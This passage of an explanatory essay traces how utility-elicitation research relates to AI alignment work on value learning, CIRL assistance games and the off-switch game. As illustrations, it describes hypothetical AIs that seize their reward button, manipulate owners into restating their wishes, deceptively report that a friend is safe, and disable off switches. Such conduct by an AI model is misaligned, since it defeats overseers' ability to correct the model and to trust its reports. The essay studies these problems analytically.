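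A second test concerned a program that divides computing resources between two servers as their clients' demands change. The problem had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, and the program asked about only 12% of the rewards. A maximin program that targeted its questions in a similar way queried 68% of them. In practice, each server would have to run simulations that take a lot of computation to answer, so asking few questions would save computation rather than people's effort. No people answered questions in either test. Regret could be calculated exactly only for small problems, although a faster approximation stayed well within 10% of the exact answer on average.

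Users can still confuse rewards with long-term value when answering bound queries. Regan and Boutilier suggested asking users to compare whole policies or trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Because a full trajectory may contain a lot of irrelevant detail, they also suggested summaries that count the events that matter. Robot-learning researchers soon started using questions about trajectories too.

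### Helping with a hidden goal

Unlike the two approaches above, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* involves a machine that works alongside the person while it is still learning what they want. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in 2007. The machine's task is a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the user's goal. Fern and Tadepalli later named this class of problems hidden-goal MDPs in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues brought the work together in a 2014 journal article with the same title as the conference paper.

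In a hidden-goal MDP, an assistant tries to maximise the same total reward as the user, and sees everything except the user's goal. The model is written ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩. S is the set of states and G is a finite set of possible goals. The user has actions A and the assistant has actions A′, which normally include doing nothing. T gives the probability of each move between states, and R gives the reward for an action in a given state under a given goal. The user follows policy π, which depends on the state and the goal. I_S and I_G are the initial probabilities of the states and goals.

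The assistant learns about the goal by updating its probabilities after each action it sees the user take, much as the carer did on hearing the baby cry. Before it has observed a user, it predicts their behaviour with the same exponential formula as Ramachandran and Amir, in which actions with higher value are more likely. It then adjusts its predictions to each user's habits.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best policy for the assistant can be as hard as solving a general POMDP, so they relied on shortcuts. The main one scores each action by its value under each possible goal, weighted by the probability of that goal:

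H(s, a) = Σ Pr(g) · Q_g(s, a), summed over all goals g.

This score assumes that the assistant will learn the true goal immediately after its next action. An action that only helps to reveal the goal therefore gets no credit. The one-step programs in Boutilier's ring example also undervalued information, but the assistant does so because its score assumes it will learn the goal whatever it does.

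The shortcuts worked well in studies with 12 computer science graduate students at Oregon State University. In one game, users crossed a grid of 49 squares to collect wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to enter each square. The assistant could open doors for them. Two versions of the assistant reduced the users' actions by 55% and 51% on average. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because users always had to open the first door themselves.

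In the other game, users cooked one of eight dishes, and the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. One version of the assistant reduced users' actions by 64%, and the other, which tended to wait until it was nearly sure of the recipe, reduced them by 54%. These savings are conservative, because Fern and colleagues measured them against the fewest actions a perfect user would have needed without help. They did not allow the assistant to pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that.

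In a third test, simulated users worked through 810 recorded requests to open or save files. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions if the user ignored them. Users needed an average of 1.23 clicks to reach the right folder, compared with 1.37 for an existing prediction program and 2.6 for the Windows default.

In all three tests, the designers listed the possible goals in advance. The model also assumes that users ignore the assistant's presence and beliefs, so they never act to show it what they want. Assistance games, which drew on this work, later dropped that assumption.

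### How close the two routes came

The observers and the questioners were using much of the same mathematics. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, consider a program that shows a user several products and asks which they prefer. To allow for mistakes, they give each product x in the set S the probability

Pr(x) = exp(γ · u(x)) / Σ exp(γ · u(y)), summed over all products y in S.

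This is Ramachandran and Amir's formula with a product's utility in place of an action's long-term value, and γ here measures reliability instead of discounting. Viappiani and Boutilier took it from research on consumer choice, where it has several names. They also proved that if users answer without error and the program looks one question ahead, the best set of products to recommend is also the best set to ask about. A shopper's choice from that set can be both a purchase and an answer, so there is little difference between observing shoppers and asking them.

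Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the rule about acting on averages, which Boutilier had derived for utilities in 2002, holds for policies and rewards. They mention preference elicitation as a use for their method, but on that subject they cite an economist and none of the elicitation work by Chajewska, Koller or Boutilier. They do cite a paper by Boutilier on machines that learn by imitation.

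Elicitation researchers had also tried inferring utilities from behaviour. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, applied the idea to decision trees, in which an agent makes a limited series of choices. They worried that people find some direct questions too hard and make errors answering them. In a decision tree, as in Ng and Russell's MDPs, each observed choice implies that the chosen option had at least as high an expected value as the alternatives. The main difference is that a decision tree attaches utilities to final outcomes, whereas an MDP can also attach rewards to the steps along the way.

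The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning one year after Ng and Russell's. Chajewska and Koller both worked at Stanford when it hosted the conference in 2000, so they probably knew of Ng and Russell's work, though the shared venue doesn't prove it.

Several people also connected the two groups. Parr, who had written papers with Russell and with Chajewska and Koller, worked with Koller again on large MDPs and was teaching Ng and Russell's paper in 2024. Ng had moved to Stanford by 2004, when he and Abbeel published *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The paper presented a method for learning tasks such as driving from an expert's demonstrations, because drivers find it hard to say how they trade off their aims. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Keeney and Raiffa had designed their interviews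 to find similar weights by asking people.

Citations between the groups were uneven. Regan and Boutilier cite Ng and Russell as well as the prenatal testing paper, and they explain how to combine observed behaviour with answers to questions. Both constrain the same set of possible rewards, so a program can use either or both. By 2011, other researchers had recast inverse reinforcement learning as a form of preference elicitation and cited work from both groups.

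Fern and colleagues, by contrast, cite neither Ng and Russell nor the utility elicitation papers, even in 2014. They knew some of Boutilier's other research, including a system that prompts people with dementia to wash their hands, which they discuss in detail. University researchers who published in the same journals and conferences could therefore also work on closely related problems without citing one another, which matters when judging the alignment writers for the same omission.

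## Early alignment writing on uncertain values, 2001 to 2015

The first alignment writers had fewer chances than Fern or Ng to come across elicitation research, because they started outside universities. In 2001 Yudkowsky published a book-length text on how to build a Friendly AI. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Creating Friendly AI*, one of its ideas was that a machine should not treat its current goals as "correct by definition". A machine that did so would treat any change to its goals as a conflict with them, but programmers could still correct the goals of a machine that accepted they might be wrong.

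*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes how this idea came about. An expected utility maximiser with a fixed utility function won't let anyone tamper with that function, so Yudkowsky looked for one that people could correct without giving the machine a reason to resist. Yudkowsky knew the mathematics but not the standard terms: "I made up silly names of my own, because I was young." A field's papers are hard to find without knowing its terms. But the remark is about utility theory in general, so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky had missed the elicitation papers.

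### What Fred would have wanted

Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent machine should aim at. The essay introduces it with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but a friend knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

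Yudkowsky wanted the machine to work out humanity's collective volition, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The machine would then act where those wishes agreed.

Some of these conditions lead to conclusions far from what people would now say. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

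To discover all this, the machine would need a detailed model of Fred's mind, perhaps from a complete readout of his brain. It would then predict what Fred would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years. Yudkowsky called Fred's actual decision "ground zero", the starting point of the extrapolation. He used "distance" to describe how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. Fred would readily agree with a result at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

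Interviews with Fred would therefore give the machine only its starting point. But the diamond example makes the gap between interviews and volition look wider than it is, because decision analysts ask people to value outcomes and can get the probabilities from someone better informed. Suppose Fred values a diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. On his own beliefs, box A has an expected utility of 0.7. An analyst can instead combine Fred's values with his friend's knowledge that the diamond is in box B, which gives box B an expected utility of 1. The prenatal testing program divided the work in this way, since the woman supplied her feelings about a miscarriage and the model supplied the risk of one.

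Steve's case is harder because Fred's mistake is in what he values. Chajewska and Koller would have asked a patient more questions if her answers looked mistaken, but they had no procedure for overruling an answer she confirmed. Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend should not overrule a confirmed answer either, because people are too unreliable at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering for other people's good. He thought a superintelligent machine needed different precautions, because it could kill a person by granting that person's request.

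Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to ask for help when a person's extrapolated wishes were both too hard to predict (high "spread") and too contradictory (high "muddle"). The AI was to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess.

Elicitation researchers had a more exact rule for when to ask. Their programs compare the expected loss from acting now with the burden of asking another question. A wide spread in a person's possible values doesn't always mean a large expected loss. If Fred might value a banana at either 0.7 or 1, and the only alternative is worth 0.6 to him, the machine should give him the banana without asking. A small doubt can also justify a question if a mistake would be disastrous. Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled.

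Yudkowsky also claimed in the essay that nobody else proposing morals for AI had allowed for the programmers getting those morals wrong. Designers of elicitation programs did assume that they didn't know the user's utilities, but they still fixed the list of outcomes and the method of learning the utilities. Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to replace the machine's method as well.

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of an incomplete list with a utility function that is a sum of components, the additive form Keeney and Raiffa had used. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and if programmers copy only the first ten into a machine, it will disregard the rest and might keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky added that human minds don't really run on utility functions, so even those ten would be approximations.

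### An agent unsure of its own utility function

Yudkowsky's essay left out the technical side of the problem. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gave a formula for a machine that is uncertain what to value. Dewey started with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to maximise the total reward it receives. Designers hope to arrange the rewards so that the agent earns them by doing what people want. Dewey objected that the agent's goal is still the reward, so a very intelligent agent will often work against its designers.

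Suppose a robot gets a point each time its owner presses a button, and the owner presses it on 90% of the days when the robot cleans the house. Cleaning earns the robot an average of 0.9 points a day. If it could seize the button and press it every day, it would get 1 point a day and have no reason to clean. The designers can make the button harder to seize, but a sufficiently capable robot would still have an incentive to seize it.

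A designer could instead give the agent a utility function over everything that happens, which could rank a clean house above a stolen button. But someone would have to specify that function correctly. Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for judging how probable each one is given the evidence.

Let h be the history of the agent's actions and observations so far, and let H be a complete history that continues h to some final time. In slightly simplified notation, the value of taking action a next is

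V(a) = Σ Pr(H | h, a) · [ Σ Pr(U | H) · U(H) ],

where the outer sum covers all complete histories and the inner sum covers all utility functions in the pool. The agent predicts how likely each complete history is if it takes action a. For each history, it works out how probable each utility function would be, given all the evidence that the history contains. It scores the history under every function, averages the scores using those probabilities, and picks the action with the highest overall average.

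The agent weights the utility functions by what it will know at the end of the history, rather than by what it knows now. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The drone doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work, but it can check. Suppose delivery to the right place is worth 1, delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and checking subtracts 0.05. If the drone weights the two possibilities by its present knowledge, each destination is worth 0.5 whatever it finds out, so it won't check. Under Dewey's formula, a history in which the drone checks and then flies to the right place is worth 0.95, because it includes the evidence that the place is right. Checking therefore adds 0.45.

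That gain is the expected value of information, minus the utility lost by asking the question. Because the histories run to a final time, Dewey's agent also counts everything that follows from a question as part of its value, as Boutilier's POMDP does. The agent would have asked the two questions that solve the ring example. Dewey arrived at much the same principle nine years after Boutilier, and none of his paper's eight references is on utility elicitation.

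According to the same post, the formula is very close to that of an ordinary maximiser. The part in square brackets depends only on the history H, so its value for each history can serve as the agent's utility function. An agent that is uncertain about its values then behaves exactly like an agent with one complicated but fixed utility function. Any caution or curiosity it shows has to come from the rule Pr(U | H).

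According to Dewey, the agents can learn any utility function as long as their designers supply a rule for what counts as evidence about it. Ramachandran and Amir had already written such a rule for observed actions, and Boutilier had written one for answers to questions. A designer could have used either to build Pr(U | H).

The formula also treats a question as just another action, and the person's wasted time counts only if the utility functions in the pool take account of it. In principle, the agent finds the best question by comparing every possible future. LessWrong's entry *Value learning* likens the design to AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. Chajewska and colleagues had avoided such a search by proving that the best threshold for a question lies where two strategies are equally good.

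Another gap is how to scale the utilities. If one function in the pool runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the second will dominate the average even if its probability is only 10%. Boutilier's suggestion of treating utilities as money would be less convincing for a machine that had to weigh liberty against safety.

A badly chosen rule for evidence would also reward the agent for manipulating people. Suppose the rule treats whatever the owner says at the end of the day as conclusive. The owner wants a difficult job done, and the agent can do it only well enough to score 0.5. If the agent can persuade the owner to say they wanted only an easy job, it will score 1, so it will try. One test for such designs, suggested in the forum post, is whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrote human brains.

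*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) contrasted learning values with learning facts. An agent that is learning new values already has some, and they affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to interfere with the process. Armstrong found that this problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warned that this case may be too restrictive. According to the forum post, Dewey had noted that an agent with well-behaved probabilities can't deliberately make a particular utility function more probable.

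Elicitation programs satisfied that condition automatically, because they treated the user's utility function as a hidden fact that questions could reveal but not alter. In the earlier example with options A and B, the program gave a 40% probability to the user valuing B above 0.6. Asking has a 40% chance of raising that probability to 100% and a 60% chance of lowering it to zero, so the average is still 40%, and the program can't expect a question to shift its beliefs in a convenient direction. This protection depends on the model being right. If a question changes what a real user wants, the program will treat the new preference as one the user already had.

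The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Dewey's proposal to a much larger audience in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One chapter compares ways to get human values into a machine, which Bostrom called the value-loading problem. Bostrom explained value learning with a sealed envelope that contains a description of some values. The machine's goal is to realise those values, but it can't read the description, so it has to gather evidence about what the envelope is likely to contain. Its goal stays the same while its beliefs about the contents change, just as an elicitation program always aims to serve its user while its beliefs about the user change.

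### A reading list on preferences

Muehlhauser and Helm, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came closer to the elicitation literature in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) than Yudkowsky or Dewey had. They argued that human values are too complex for anyone to write down. They imagined an all-powerful genie that enforces whatever moral principles it is given, literally and forever. If told to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone.

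They also cited evidence that people don't know their own desires. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly gave him the other photograph instead. Very few men noticed the swap. The rest explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had chosen looked solemn.

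This result should worry anyone who plans to ask people what they want. It mainly casts doubt on people's explanations, whereas elicitation programs ask for comparisons, which the men made before the swap. But their failure to notice the wrong face suggests that some of them never had a strong preference. If so, a precise utility for each face would mean little.

Muehlhauser and Helm favoured Yudkowsky's approach of extrapolating people's values. They ended by suggesting that economists, neuroscientists and AI researchers extend existing work on "choice modelling" and "preference acquisition" to extract preferences from behaviour and brain activity. For choice modelling, which infers preferences from people's choices, they cited conference proceedings edited by Stephane Hess and Andrew Daly. For preference acquisition, they cited a 2011 overview of preferences in AI by Carmel Domshlak, Souhila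 Kaci and others, and a book by Kaci. They didn't cite any particular results from these works or mention how to choose which questions to ask people.

Muehlhauser and Helm credited a 2004 paper by Nielsen and Jensen with the first practical algorithms for learning a utility function from behaviour that may be inconsistent. Nielsen and Jensen treated inconsistent choices as random departures from a "true" utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm proposed a different explanation based on neuroscience. The brain seems to have several systems for valuing actions, including one that plans ahead using a model of the world and another that repeats whatever worked before. If people would on reflection endorse only the planning system, researchers should try to learn its utility function and treat the influence of the others as interference.

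The two explanations can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a woman takes cake 70% of the time when offered it. If her errors are random, she prefers having cake to going without. But perhaps 60% of her choices come from habit, and in those she always takes the cake, while the other 40% come from her planning system, and in those she takes it only a quarter of the time. She would still take it 70% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7), but she would usually decline when using the system she endorses. Her choices alone can't show which explanation is correct, so a machine would also need data on which choices came from habit. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that neuroscience would provide this information.

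Muehlhauser and Helm identified a real weakness in the elicitation programs, whose simulated users made random errors or none. But their proposal was only a sketch, which they presented as a preliminary step. It also assumed that the planning system has a consistent utility function to find, which they offered only as a possibility.

Muehlhauser and Helm also cited Keeney and Raiffa's book, but in a footnote about Arrow's theorem rather than for its interview methods. The theorem shows that no voting rule can combine people's rankings into a group ranking while satisfying a few reasonable conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that this is a severe problem only if preferences are mere rankings, and that neuroscientists had recently found that the brain encodes preferences as quantities. Decision analysts could already obtain such quantities with the standard gamble. But quantities alone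 don't settle how to combine people's preferences, because one person's scale can't be compared with another's.

Other people on LessWrong also knew something of this research. *Preference*, a wiki entry by pedrochaves, Grognor and Vladimir_Nesov last updated in September 2012, described AI as having robust methods for handling preferences. These methods first extracted preferences from a user, for instance through a series of questions and answers, and then built a mathematical model of them.

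A comment under another LessWrong post, *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI*, explains why such methods might not satisfy alignment writers. The commenter compared an inaccurate statement of preferences to a wish made to a genie. People check a wish against the futures they can imagine, but the genie can choose any future it can bring about. A car-rental program may search 62 billion cars, but it has no such advantage over its customer, because each car is a combination of 26 familiar attributes.

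### Wind patterns before brains

Soares (2015) developed this objection in more detail in *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI announced in *New report* as one of six reports setting out its research agenda. Soares's example was a machine that learns to recognise happiness from faces and voices and then tries to produce as much of it as possible. The machine could do this most efficiently by building vast numbers of tiny animatronic figures that imitate happy people. These would meet its goal as specified, because the goal covered the number of happy-looking figures but not their size or moral worth.

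Soares compared this to a theorem in linear programming, a method for finding the best point within a set of linear constraints. If a best point exists, there is always one at a corner of the permitted region, where some of the variables are as extreme as the constraints allow. A powerful machine will similarly tend to push its plans to extremes, including in respects that its goal leaves out. Soares cites a real case in which an evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillating circuit, turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. The task did not rule this out because the designers had never thought of it.

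Soares suggested that a machine might learn values from outcomes that people have labelled good or bad, but the examples can leave out important cases. If the good examples all show real people being happy, and no example labels a happy-looking figure without a brain as worthless, the machine may treat a happy appearance as enough. A safe learner would have to detect that the examples don't settle whether a brain matters, and ask. Soares called this "ambiguity identification" and listed it as an open problem.

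Examples leave many things unsettled. Soares imagined a machine that spends its first week asking the programmers about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether brains are necessary. The machine may not recognize that brains matter more than wind, even though this seems obvious to people.

Chajewska, Boutilier and their colleagues had studied the order in which to ask questions, and the expected value of information helps solve Soares's problem. Suppose the machine can either build the figures or help real people. The figures are worth 1 if brains don't matter and 0 if they do, while helping people is worth 0.6 in either case. The machine thinks it equally likely that brains do or don't matter. Without asking, it should help people, because the figures are worth only 0.5 on average. If it asks about brains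 first, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the question is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

The machine may be just as unsure whether people care about wind. But if the wind would be the same under both plans, no answer could change which plan is better, so asking would be useless. The machine can tell from its own plans that the question about brains is more important, so it would ask that one on the first day, without any special insight into human nature.

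This result depends on the prior. If the machine starts out 99% sure that brains don't matter, building the figures has an expected value of 0.99, and asking first raises that only to 0.996, a gain of 0.006. If taking up the programmers' time loses 0.02, the machine will build the figures without asking. Chajewska and Koller estimated their prior from interviews with earlier patients, but no such interviews exist for outcomes that no one has imagined.

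Minimax regret would be safer here, because it doesn't depend on how likely the machine thinks each possibility is. Building the figures could lose 0.6 and helping people could lose at most 0.4, so the machine would help people, and it could reduce its regret to zero by asking about brains. It would make the same choice even if it thought the chance that brains mattered was one in a million, provided it hadn't ruled the possibility out.

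Neither method helps if the machine's set of possible utility functions omits brains altogether. Every function in the set then gives the animatronic figures a value of 1, so the machine calculates that it loses nothing by building them and has no reason to ask anything. All the elicitation programs described earlier share this weakness, because their designers chose the outcomes or attributes in advance. A missing attribute could lead Soares's machine to create a world of these figures, a far worse result than the few dissatisfied customers it means for a car-rental company.

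Soares assumed that the machine would have a detailed model of the world, presumably including brains, wind and much else. It would then have too many possible questions and no sensible prior over them. Soares proposed studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, and suggested that a machine with a good model of humans could infer that they probably care about brains. That would supply the prior needed to calculate the expected value of information, so the two lines of research could have complemented each other.

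Soares also discussed inverse reinforcement learning, citing Ng and Russell, and argued that existing versions don't capture the whole problem. In one example, a person asks a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that the friend is safe, and spend the resources it saves on improving the person's life. If the person believes the report, they may prefer what they observe, even though they would be appalled to learn what had happened. A standard gamble avoids this particular trap because the person judges the outcome itself, here the friend's safety, rather than how things appear.

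Soares pointed out that a machine can't simply avoid influencing its operator, because every question has some effect on the person who answers it. A superintelligent machine that searches for moral arguments and asks a human whether each one is valid may find an invalid argument so persuasive that the human approves it. Braziunas and Boutilier had also worried about the wording and order of questions, but their programs did not search for persuasive wording.

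### "Not really"

Readers discussed *The Value Learning Problem* in a LessWrong thread of the same name. One pointed out that ambiguity identification is a classic question in research on how people learn concepts, and recommended their own paper and the work of the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. *The Value Learning Problem* soon cited both. Another reader was relieved to hear this, because they had expected to have to tell Friendly AI researchers about years of work in computational cognitive science.

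Someone else asked whether the paper covered the existing literature on preference learning, the branch of machine learning that predicts people's rankings and choices. The person who answered was probably Soares or a colleague, since they could add citations to the paper. They replied "Not really", explaining that the paper mentioned reinforcement learning and briefly discussed inverse reinforcement learning, but that they weren't aware of much other preference learning literature relevant to "highly advanced systems learning all of human values".

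One critic couldn't believe that there were no relevant papers on learning utility functions from examples, and linked to one after searching for a minute. The critic thought Soares's paper should assess the existing literature so that readers could see which approaches were worth exploring first.

The reply is useful evidence because it records a reason given at the time. The person answering knew of a neighbouring field and had judged most of what they knew of it irrelevant. But the question was about preference learning, which has a different research community from utility elicitation, so we can't tell from the exchange whether anyone at MIRI had read Chajewska or Boutilier. The reason is only partly convincing. Preference researchers had no method for discovering considerations that their models left out, and a machine that had to learn all of human values would need one. But a machine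 that tries its programmers' patience with two weeks of questions about wind and elevation is choosing its questions badly, and elicitation researchers had published several better ways to choose them.

The thread left the question unresolved, and in January 2020 another LessWrong reader asked in *What is the relationship between preference learning and value learning?* why the two fields so seldom cited each other when they seemed closely related.

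## Assistance games from 2016

Soares had argued that existing forms of inverse reinforcement learning did not capture the whole problem of learning human values. A Berkeley group, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016), agreed that it fell short, and in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* they proposed a model in which the person and the robot work together. They gave two reasons why a robot shouldn't simply infer a person's reward function and adopt it. The first is that a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning would learn to seek coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

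The second is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as though nobody were learning from them. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

### Letting the person teach

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Later writers call such models assistance games. Formally, the game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. S is the set of world states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward both players receive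 if the true parameter is θ. P₀ is the probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor.

The human learns θ at the start. The robot knows only P₀ and never observes the rewards it earns, but it can learn about θ by observing the state of the world and what the human does. A CIRL robot's reward depends on θ and on what actually happens, so it has no reward button to seize, unlike Dewey's cleaning robot, which could have gained by seizing its button.

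Planning for two players with different information is usually very hard, because each has to reason about everything the other might have seen. In a CIRL game, the players' information differs only in θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "take bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The hidden state combines the state of the world with θ, so it has |S|·|Θ| possible values, or 1,000 if there are 100 world states and ten possible reward functions.

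The robot's belief about θ is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning it summarizes everything useful in the game's history. There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and this belief. The human also has to track the robot's belief to know what the robot still needs to learn.

Boutilier's 2002 model of elicitation was also a POMDP with the person's utilities in the hidden state:

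| | Boutilier's elicitation model | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the machine | The user's utility function | The reward parameter θ |
| What the machine must remember | Its belief about the utilities | Its belief about θ, plus the state of the world |
| What the machine can do | Ask a question at a known cost, or make a decision and stop | Act in the world repeatedly; asking may be one of its actions |
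| What the person does | Answers by a fixed rule, with occasional errors | Chooses actions with an eye to what the machine will learn from them |

CIRL's main advance is that the human may choose an action because of what the robot will conclude from it, whereas Boutilier's user answers questions without considering what the program will conclude. Boutilier had suggested using game theory for systems that pursue their own profit, where users have a reason to hide their preferences. In CIRL both players want the same thing, so the human has a reason to reveal them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Boutilier on coordination between agents, but not his elicitation model.

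"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues as a special case of CIRL in which θ specifies the goal. It distinguishes CIRL from their model on the grounds that Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the environment, so their model could not represent a human who wants to teach the robot.

The reduction to a POMDP finds the best the two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. This is an important limitation because nobody can program a real person to follow an agreed policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and they leave open how a person and a robot would come to understand each other's signals.

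### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why people should sometimes teach robots. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

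Considered on its own, the robot's turn is an ordinary elicitation problem. The robot can learn nothing more before it acts, so it should act on its average estimate of θ, following Boutilier's rule. With no information, that average is 1/2. Ninety of either item would be worth 45 and the mixture is worth 50, so the robot makes the mixture.

Suppose the robot could first ask whether θ is above some threshold. Chajewska and colleagues had proved that the best threshold lies where two strategies are equally good. Here that happens at 4/9, 1/2 and 5/9, and 1/2 is the best of the three. If the answer is yes, θ is 3/4 on average, and 90 paperclips are worth 67.5. If the answer is no, 90 staples are worth the same. Asking therefore raises the expected value by 17.5. Knowing θ exactly would raise it only to about 67.8, because the robot would act differently only when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, where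 it would make the mixture.

In the game, the robot learns from what the human makes. A human who acts as if alone makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below, so the robot learns exactly what it would have learned from the question. On average, the human's two items are worth 1.5 and the robot's output is worth 67.5, for a total of 69.

The human can do better. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more than paperclips. If the human makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, and the robot then makes 90 staples worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth 1, and a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's output is then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

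In the best pair of policies, the human makes one paperclip and one staple whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). At the upper threshold, 92 paperclips are worth 51, the same as 51 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the thresholds but not the average rewards, which can be calculated from the payoffs. With teaching, the pair's average reward is about 69.27, compared with a maximum of 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start.

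The example proves that acting as if alone is not always the human's best policy, even when the robot expects it. It doesn't show that teaching makes much difference, since teaching adds only 0.27 here, or about 0.4%. After learning that θ is above 1/2, the robot could do slightly better by asking a second free question, whether θ is above 5/9. That would add 0.28, and the human could make only their favourite item. In this case, teaching is mostly a substitute for a question the robot couldn't ask.

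A second test suggests that teaching also helps in larger problems. A simulated human steered a robot across a grid with several rewarding areas, and the robot then had to navigate alone from a random starting point. An expert human acting as if alone went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A human who was teaching also visited the other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots taught this way lost significantly less reward than those that had watched the expert. They learned best when they modelled the human as good at the task but not perfect, because random behaviour would reveal nothing about the reward and many different reward functions would lead a perfect human along the same path.

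*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives a case in which the gain from teaching is much larger. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, imagine a human and a robot who take turns to finish a structure of blocks. The human wants either two more blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. If the robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, a block at the side is weak evidence, since it fits both designs. Let b be the robot's initial probability that the human wants two side blocks. After seeing the human place one there, the robot raises it to

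2b / (1 + b).

If b starts at 0.2, it rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and finishes the wrong structure. The human can't prevent this, because placing a block on top would mislead the robot even more. A robot that expects the human to teach it infers that someone who wanted a block on top would have put it there, so it correctly adds a second block at the side. Unlike the paperclip maker, this human gives up nothing by signalling.

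### The off switch as a question

The same Berkeley group used CIRL to study whether a robot would let people turn it off. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason.

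The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, but doesn't know U. It has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. Without the human's decision, the best the robot can do is choose between the average of U and 0. The gain from waiting is

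Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either above or below zero.

The gain is also the expected value of information of a single question, "Is U above zero?" Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18, a gain of 8 over booking at once.

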